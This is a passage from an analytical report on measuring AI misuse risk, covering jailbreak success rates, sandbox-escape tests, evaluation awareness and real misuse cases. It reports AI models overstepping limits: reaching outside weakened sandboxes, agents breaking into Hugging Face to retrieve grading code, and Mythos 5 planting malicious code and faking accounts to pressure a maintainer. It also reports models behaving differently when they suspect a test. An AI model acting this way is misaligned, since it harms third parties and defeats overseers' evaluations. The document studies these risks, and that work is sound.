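Red-teamers also give a model an ordinary job in a staged scenario and count how often it does something dangerous that nobody asked for. This rate measures the model's own behaviour, while the share of forbidden requests it grants measures its safeguards against users. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by refusing every forbidden request but breaking into a computer to finish a routine task.

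### The 88% headline

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) gave a headline success rate of 88%. It reported that Cisco, a US networking company, had got past the bioweapon safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. A reader could easily conclude that these chatbots help with biological weapons almost nine times out of ten.

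The 88.3% figure matches the top rate in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report that Cisco had published in May. The report tested 15 closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. That rate belongs to one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched off. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 73%, OpenAI's models ranged from 12% to 25%, and Anthropic's from 11% to 16%. The requests covered many subjects, so none of these is a rate for biological weapons.

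Success rates depend heavily on the subjects tested. Across all 15 models, Cisco's attacks succeeded in 61% of attempts involving murder, 48% of those involving branded content and under 4% of those involving bomb threats. The same models would have had lower overall rates in a test with more attempts involving bomb threats and fewer involving murder. Cisco also deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed, and Conley and Chang warn readers not to treat the results as "an absolute ground-truth harm rate".

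The rates also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. Cisco ran one test with single prompts and another in which the attacker could respond to the model over several turns:

| Model | Single prompts | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
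| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

On single prompts, GPT-5.4 looks about as safe as Claude Opus 4.5, but over several turns its attack success rate is more than twice as high. Conley and Chang conclude that single-prompt scores are a poor guide to how well a model resists a persistent attacker, and the table supports this. Oddly, Nova 2 Lite looks safer over several turns, even though an attacker could always stop after one. The two tests probably differed in their requests or their method of counting attempts, so part of the gap for the other models may have the same cause.

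Even the rate for several turns is a rate per attempt, and an attacker may need only one success. If a model gives way in 11.2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 45% of the time, and at least one of 20 about 91% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse some requests however often someone asks. Still, two teams can report very different figures for the same model if one counts attempts and the other counts requests that the model eventually answered.

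Switching on Grok's reasoning mode halved its attack success rate, so this one setting mattered more than most differences between companies. Cisco also tested the models without the filters that developers and their customers add to finished products, and those filters may block some of these attacks. All of the models predate June 2026, so the ranking is out of date.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether the answers were any good. Cisco recorded whether each attack achieved its objective as the test defined it, which is different from having an expert check that the instructions would work. In the Active Site laboratory trial, the models gave novices a lot of wrong advice even with their safety classifiers off. A red team that checked only whether the models complied with the request would have counted many of those answers as successes.

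### Hours of expert work

A success rate also depends on who is attacking. AISI deals with this by using expert attackers and measuring how long they take. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request, and they have found one in every system they have tested. The time they needed therefore distinguishes strong safeguards from weak ones better than whether they succeeded.

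AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the later model's, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The increase in time is better evidence of progress than a lower attack success rate on a fixed list of prompts would be, because a developer can train a model to refuse the prompts on a list without making it much harder to attack in other ways.

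Expert hours have weaknesses as a measure. A comparison of two models is weak evidence about other models, and hours of work are hard to compare between teams. The ten-minute attack was quick because it used a weakness that was already public. If someone published the seven-hour attack, others might also need only minutes to repeat it until the developer fixed the problem. Expert hours are therefore a good estimate of the time needed to find an attack but can greatly overestimate the time needed to copy one.

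AISI found that the safeguards on some recent systems fell to basic, widely available attacks, while others took specialists many hours to break. Safeguards against biological misuse are among the strongest, and the same model is often much easier to break on other subjects. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any attack. AISI attributes these differences mostly to how much work developers put into safeguards. In a public competition, general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so a high capability score is little reason to expect strong safeguards.

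### Weak models, strong models and open ones

A red-team success rate measures only how often a model grants harmful requests, and the usefulness of the answers varies by model. Suppose a weak model grants 90% of harmful requests but only 1% of its answers are usable, while a strong model grants 10% and half of its answers are usable. An attacker gets a usable answer in about 1% of attempts with the weak model and 5% with the strong one, so the strong model is more dangerous despite its much lower red-team success rate.

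For the same reason, a developer could report a steady red-team success rate while the risk rises because its models are improving. If only 5% of the strong model's answers had been usable a year earlier, the danger per attempt would have grown tenfold with no change in that rate.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Someone who got past Fable's safeguards would have access to much the same abilities as a Mythos user. In AISI's tests, successful attacks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

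Cisco's low attack success rates for some closed models can't be applied to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can easily remove an open model's refusals and switch off its filters, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that in an earlier study of open models, Cisco's attacks succeeded at rates from 26% for Google's model to 93% for Mistral's. Even Google's model is probably less protected than the 26% suggests, because Cisco tested it as released and an attacker can modify it.

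In late 2025 open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. An attacker who got no help from a well-defended model might therefore have had to wait less than a year for an undefended one of similar ability. AISI also notes that building a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. It concludes that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay misuse, giving defenders time to prepare, but can't prevent it altogether. Removing harmful material from the training data may keep some dangerous knowledge out of open models, though AISI considers it unclear how well this works in practice.

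### Reaching outside a weakened sandbox

Anthropic has published detailed figures on how models behave when nobody asks them to do harm. Developers often confine AI agents to a sandbox, a closed-off workspace that restricts their access to files, tools and networks. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

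*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes what appears to be the same test. Each scenario gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a hole in it, and something outside the sandbox would help the model finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives further details. Anthropic built 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and ran the models without the safeguards of its finished products. The instructions might stress urgency, but they never told or permitted the model to leave the sandbox. A stronger sandbox surrounded the weak one to protect real systems.

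Anthropic separately counts how often a model reaches outside its sandbox, uses what it finds there, and uses it without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used something without authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6%. Unauthorised use was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. The 3.1% figure for Mythos 5.2 seems to include all use, authorised or not. The same results could therefore be reported as a model trying to leave its sandbox in at least a fifth of scenarios, or as a model misusing what it finds in fewer than one in 50.

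If each model attempted 1,700 scenarios once, 3.1% and 3.3% would be about 53 and 56 cases, a difference that chance easily explains. The fall from 39% is much too large to be chance. A capability score would suggest the opposite of this fall, since Anthropic reported both better bug hunting and fewer escapes for the same model (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). But better behaviour does not necessarily mean less danger. O’Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can take more serious actions once outside. If a model misbehaved a twelfth as often but did 100 times as much damage each time, the expected harm would rise about eightfold.

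The rates also don't measure how often such opportunities arise in real work. Suppose a model misuses 1% of its opportunities. A million tasks would then lead to one case of misuse if one task in 10,000 provides an opportunity, but 100 cases if one task in 100 does. Anthropic warns that the results are not probabilities for real use.

Simple instructions made the models reach outside their sandbox 68% to 96% less often. Anthropic told them what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could not access, and to stop and report if they lacked permission. It then added a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it ran. With all of these in place, unauthorised use fell to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. These results probably overstate how well the automatic check works, because Anthropic had used the same test to tune it. Zero cases in 1,700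 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.2%, which could still matter for a company running millions of tasks.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models behave better. It thinks training them to respect boundaries may have helped, but they may also have become better at recognising tests. In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

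Suspicion on that scale makes a low rate of bad behaviour much harder to interpret. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 scenarios and misbehaves only in two of the other four. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%, but its rate when it suspects nothing is 50%, although four cases are far too few to estimate that second rate with any confidence. However, a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or act on it, so the low rates are not necessarily misleading.

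Anthropic's investigators examine a model's internal activity for signs that it treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how far this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The omission is serious because, without that estimate, nobody can tell whether to adjust the sandbox rates up or down.

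A model that suspects it is being tested may act less carefully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In this case, that belief may have made harmful behaviour more likely, so the measured rate could overstate how often the model would act this way if it thought the targets were real.

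But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and may sometimes have been an excuse. They found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly decides its targets are imaginary can do as much damage as one that knows they are real.

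Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence of danger than good behaviour is of safety. Anthropic's risk ratings are consistent with this. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 then explains that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In November, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, not "very low", despite much better sandbox results for Mythos 5.2.

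## Observed misuse and real incidents

Staged tests can't show for certain whether a model would behave the same way in real use. Records of misuse and incidents avoid this problem because they describe real events, but they include only what somebody noticed. Developers can see what people ask their models to do but rarely learn what happened next. Government agencies and security companies hear mostly from victims, who know about the damage but often can't tell which tools the attacker used.

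### 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds points for how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

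The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. A rise this large among 832 accounts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the way Anthropic found and chose the accounts could explain part of it.

The 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic investigated and banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because the company knew enough about these users to map their techniques. The share of riskier accounts in this subset can rise even if the total number of riskier accounts doesn't. For example, if the first half contained 200 riskier accounts out of 600 and the second half contained 200 out of 357, the share would rise from 33% to 56%. The share would also rise if investigators started writing fuller notes on serious cases, because more of those cases would then qualify for the study.

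Guru and colleagues say that the number of attackers using AI is growing. They may well be right, but these figures can't establish it because, as they acknowledge, better detection may have contributed to the higher share of risky accounts.

The risk score also measures concern rather than harm, so someone who builds working malware but never uses it can still score highly. Guru and colleagues designed it this way so that investigators would notice such people early, and they say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

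Of the 832 attacker accounts, 560 (67%) used AI to write malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network). In RAND's hacking trial, too, AI helped novices most with the early steps. The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, partly because the scoring gives extra weight to lateral movement.

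Attackers' skill made little difference to how many techniques they used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. A spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30, no more than some low-risk accounts, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. Its operators had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input.

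### Seven kinds of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. The cases are good evidence of what some people have already done with AI, but they don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones.

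Several hacking cases involved few people or inexperienced ones. One French-speaking activist used stolen access to AI models for a month to attack European political parties and media organisations, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. In another case, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

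The fraud cases include a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas chatting with at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, so a reviewer could not have detected the fraud from a single conversation.

A group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for weapons. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but they had already built simulation tools that work without Claude, so the ban probably did not end the project.

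Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Stronger safeguards may be part of the reason. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to two models that its staff thought were less protected. But Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only on June 9 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026), which left less than three months for anyone to misuse it and for Anthropic to notice.

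### Five biology cases

Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its own products for biological weapons. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim that the scientists involved intended harm.

| User | Work | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a platform that resold access | Grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | Safeguards blocked the requests, but Claude later helped edit reports of the research |
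| Researcher | Planning of experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Only Anthropic's weakest models helped, mostly with clerical work |
| Customer of another reseller | Grant application on how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| Researcher | Collection and redesign of venom toxins, with a stated medical purpose | Safeguards let most of the work through |
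| Researcher | Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Safeguards let most of the work through |

In the first case, the platform's developer arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The safeguards limited what Claude contributed but did not stop the research.

Anthropic designed its biology filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so the filter let through much of the work on new toxins. A vaccine researcher and a weapons scientist may also send nearly the same request. Even the person asking may not know what the work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Any count of biological misuse therefore depends heavily on investigators' judgement. When Anthropic checked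 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

In the five cases, scientists working on dangerous agents wanted Claude enough to get around its regional restrictions, which is evidence of demand. The cases are only weak evidence of uplift because the scientists were already trained, and some probably had well-equipped laboratories, so they might have done much the same work without AI. Anthropic does not treat the cases as a sign that an attack is imminent.

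### Reports from governments

On November 24, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) described attacks on many victims that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen since September. The attackers were using security-testing tools, the best known of which is Artex, in which AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks but no new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined the tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, as *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also reported.

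Without a figure, "a marked rise" could mean a third more attacks or several times as many. The claim also seems to conflict with what NCSC officials had said three weeks earlier, when they presented the agency's annual review. They warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, but experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws that software makers were finding (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Timing may explain the difference, because the review, which includes NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), covers the year to August 31, just before the reported rise began. Both statements could also be true, because attackers can use AI more often without carrying out more attacks.

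The rise fits the NCSC's earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security updates.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). Otto reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) that Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued alerts about familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

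On December 5 the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which calls AI "super intelligence" because of a presidential order. It dates the campaigns to at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. According to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, the FBI did not name the affected US agencies or the attackers and announced no arrests.

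So many agencies report the rise that it is unlikely to be one office's mistake. But they share information and read each other's notices, so their reports are not fully independent.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). At that pace, the month's total would be about 1,600, at least eight times the spring level. The number of attacks may have risen less, because one break-in can produce many reports. The ShinyHunters case would have produced 200 if all 200 customers had reported the theft of their data.

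The NCSC published another warning on December 1, this time based on a test. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urges organisations to respond to rapid progress in leading models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved AISI's hardest practice network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. That makes the test more realistic than a puzzle with a built-in solution, but the result is still a capability score. It doesn't mean that criminals have used these models in the same way. The attacks that the NCSC described in November relied partly on cheap open models.

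### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test, without any human attacker directing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

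On July 19, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in November.

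The break-in is better treated as one incident, because the 700 agents shared information and so did not decide to attack independently. It proves that AI agents can attack an outside company without being instructed to, but a single incident is a poor basis for estimating how often this will happen.

The same month, AISI ran a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). In replays, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often included the claim that they were being tested.

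Both incidents happened during tests, where investigators had records of what the agents did. A company using agents for routine work may not keep such records or look at them closely. In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, including how to report them (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Any count of these incidents will therefore depend partly on which companies choose to report them.

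### What detection misses

The number of recorded misuse cases is the true number multiplied by the share detected. If 1,000 people misuse a model and the developer catches 20% of them, it will report 200 cases. If it catches 40% the next year, it will report 400, even though misuse has not changed. Conversely, if misuse doubles but half of the attackers move to a model the developer can't monitor, the developer will report the same number of cases as before.

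When someone runs an open model on their own computer, its developer has no record of the requests and no account to ban. Johnson reports that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that many attackers use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Anthropic's figures would not include this activity. Some attackers also use several models at once. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a researcher in China connected targeting software built with Claude to a separate model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not see what it did.

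Misuse through stolen accounts also goes uncounted at first. An attacker using a company's stolen account appears in the developer's records as that company. The developer may eventually notice, but until then it counts the misuse as ordinary business use.

Governments can learn about attacks that use open models because victims still suffer damage. But this depends on detecting the attacks, which is fairly easy for now because current tools create a lot of suspicious traffic. Martin reports that the NCSC warns future tools may be stealthier. Recorded attacks could then fall even as actual attacks increased.

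Publicity can increase the number of reported incidents. After the FBI first described the signs of an Artex attack on November 13, organisations that read the notice could recognise attacks they would previously have missed or called something else. Reports made after such a notice are therefore poor evidence of a trend unless investigators apply the same test to older incidents.

Counting attackers' tools is a poor way to measure how many attacks occur. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Most first appeared after GitHub stopped hosting the tool in October, so the removal evidently did not stop it from spreading. But some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers, and the count doesn't show how many attacks people launched from the rest.

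### Deciding whether AI was involved

AI developers have direct evidence that an attacker used AI, because they can read the requests. Other investigators usually have to infer AI use from how the attack unfolded. The FBI looks for very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of credentials found during the attack. Artex sometimes leaves its name in a victim's records, although attackers can change such labels.

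Apparent signs of AI use in an attack can mislead investigators in both directions. Ordinary automated programs also send requests very quickly, so investigators may blame AI for an attack that didn't use it. They may also miss AI's role when someone asks a chatbot to write malware and then runs the attack by hand, which may leave no sign of AI. Such missed cases could be common, since two-thirds of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude to write malware. In Japan, people think many of the October breaches involved AI, but that belief is much weaker evidence than a record of the requests.

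AI can also cause disruption without any attacker. US government systems and Microsoft services suffered widespread outages in the autumn. Skinner says officials blamed most of them on technical problems, and Johnson says some seem to have happened because organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found. Lists of AI-assisted attacks or banned accounts would not include that damage.

### What would have happened anyway

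Even when AI was clearly involved in an attack, it may not have made much difference. Suppose a criminal group breaks into 10 companies a month without AI, then starts using AI in every attack and breaks into 15. The count of AI-assisted break-ins rises from zero to 15 a month, but AI has added only five. The count would also rise if every group switched to AI and none became more successful.

The NCSC and CISA both say that attackers are using familiar methods against known weaknesses, so many of the victims were already open to attack. But CISA also says that AI tools increase both the number of organisations that attackers target and the variety of routes they try. An organisation with an old, obscure flaw may have been safe mainly because nobody had time to look for it. Tools that search continuously with little human effort can expose that organisation to a successful attack that would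 not otherwise have happened.

In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. The agent succeeded after 90 minutes. The instructions were so basic that someone with little skill could have written them, though a skilled hacker might also have used AI just to save time.

Anthropic tries to estimate uplift in its hacking cases by judging how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It says several of the campaigns would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. The claim is plausible for the lone activist, but it is an expert judgement with no control group. Anthropic also knows much more about what these attackers did with Claude than about what they could have done without it.

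Japan's figure is more useful on this point because it covers all reported breaches by unauthorised access, whatever tools the attackers used. A switch from older tools to AI could not by itself raise that total. The timing also fits, since Artex came out in July and attackers were misusing it by August. But a newly discovered flaw in popular software, or one attack on a large supplier, could also cause a jump in reports. An analysis of how the October breaches happened would be much stronger evidence than the total alone.

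### Harms too rare to count

Hacking and fraud happen often enough for investigators to look for trends, compare victims and correct their methods. Mass-casualty attacks may be too rare for any of this. Suppose AI creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, but there would be about a 90% chance of no such attack in ten years.

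A short record without an attack is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Three years with no attacks would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about one a year. The earlier years would also have involved weaker models, so they are a poor guide to the danger from the latest models.

Incident records might miss even a real attack. Chikungunya already spreads naturally, and Anthropic points out that a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. Investigators might therefore never look for an attacker or check whether AI was involved.

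For these harms, the available record mostly covers earlier stages, such as suspicious research, blocked requests and attempts to evade bans. To use this evidence to estimate the probability of an attack, researchers would need to know how many of the people involved intend harm, how many could complete the remaining steps, and how much AI improves their chances. Anthropic's five biology cases include none of these numbers.

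## Whether direct measures arrive in time

Incident records are unlikely to give early warning of a mass-casualty attack. Uplift trials are the most direct alternative, but they help only if their results arrive in time to act on.

### How long a trial takes

Four people worked full-time for more than a year on the Active Site laboratory trial, according to Luca Righetti's February 2026 essay for METR. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 participants before the eight weeks of laboratory work could begin. That work ended in late August 2025, and the results came out about six months later. AI companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running.

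By publication, the models participants had started with were nearly eight months old or older. Time horizons grow about 2.2-fold in eight months if they double every seven months, and about 4.7-fold if they double every 3.6 months. Time horizons mostly measure software work, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much models had improved at biology.

Money was a smaller problem. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology benchmark and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, and he expects later trials to go faster. A repeat could reuse the tasks, but participants would still need weeks to do them, and someone would have to search hundreds of pages of conversations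 for bad advice.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also points to legal obstacles. Researchers who study how AI helps with weapons, or who publish what they find, could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. Governments also keep much of the relevant data secret.

Hacking trials avoid many of these problems, but RAND's was still slow. Each participant had only eight hours, yet the trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and Aguirre and colleagues published the results on May 28. They had tested only models from 2025, and Anthropic had announced a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, in April.

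Companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends, according to Righetti. For now, a trial like Active Site's would give a more precise answer, but only months after release, too late to inform the release decision. A small trial can be done in time. Anthropic's trials with about ten people per group took only a few days of participants' time, but groups that small can easily miss a real effect or exaggerate one.

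Aguirre and colleagues suggest focusing on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Trials of single steps would be faster, but researchers would have to know which step was the bottleneck. In the Active Site trial, a reanalysis of the notebooks found that most of the cloning failures had begun with bad plans, although hands-on work had initially looked like the main obstacle.

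Capability scores can also be slow when evaluators need a new test. KBY Technologies reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest practice network, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Scores are faster than direct measures only while evaluators have harder tests ready.

### Hacking in 2026

The reported rise in attacks in 2026 makes it possible to compare how early several warnings about hacking came. Martin (2026) reported on September 22, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC later dated the start of the rise to that month.

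| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview because of a leap in hacking ability | Capability scores |
| May 28 | RAND publishes its trial of 2025 models, with few significant effects | Uplift trial |
| June | RAND reports that an AI agent solved every challenge from the trial | Capability test |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Incident |
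| September 22 | Martin reports no comparable rise in attacks | Observed misuse |
| November 3 | NCSC officials warn of a coming rise, but experts have not yet seen one in exploitation | Observed misuse |
| November 24 | The NCSC reports a marked rise since September | Observed misuse |

The April scores gave about five months' warning before September, RAND's retest about three and the Hugging Face break-in about two. RAND's trial also came out about three months before September, but anyone who relied on it would have expected little change. Reports of attacks gave no warning of the rise, because the NCSC announced it two to three months after it began.

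Those reports could still be an early warning of something worse. The NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Martin. If such an attack is the harm that matters, the November report may have come in plenty of time.

The sequence is weaker evidence for scores than it appears from the dates. The attackers relied on cheap open models and resold access, and there is no indication that they used Mythos Preview. Martin also reports the NCSC's view that the attackers' tools gave them no capability beyond a typical attacker's. Much weaker models than Mythos Preview may therefore have been enough, and the release of the Artex hacking tool in July may have mattered more than any model. If so, the April scores came before the rise but did not measure its cause.

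Some organisations did act on the early warnings. Anthropic gave selected organisations about two months to use Mythos Preview to look for software flaws before it released a model of the same class to the public in June. The Record reported that the NCSC had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates to fix newly discovered flaws. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months.

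Five months was too short for some of the other responses. Britain first described Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, in July. By November the government had set aside £60 million for the first phase, but the network wasn't protecting anyone yet. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't adopt AI as quickly as attackers. An attacker can easily tell whether an exploit works, while a defender's success is harder to measure, and a mistaken patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect.

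More advance warning might not have helped many of the victims. The NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, and it had been recommending that practice for years.

### Biology since 2025

In biology the capability scores also came first, but the trial that followed made the danger look smaller. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat most expert virologists on a virology troubleshooting test. In Active Site's trial that summer, access to o3 and similar models made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. People judging the danger had the virology scores about ten months before the trial results came out.

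The trial changed some estimates of risk, but not by much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts to estimate the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. They defined this as an accidental or deliberate release that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

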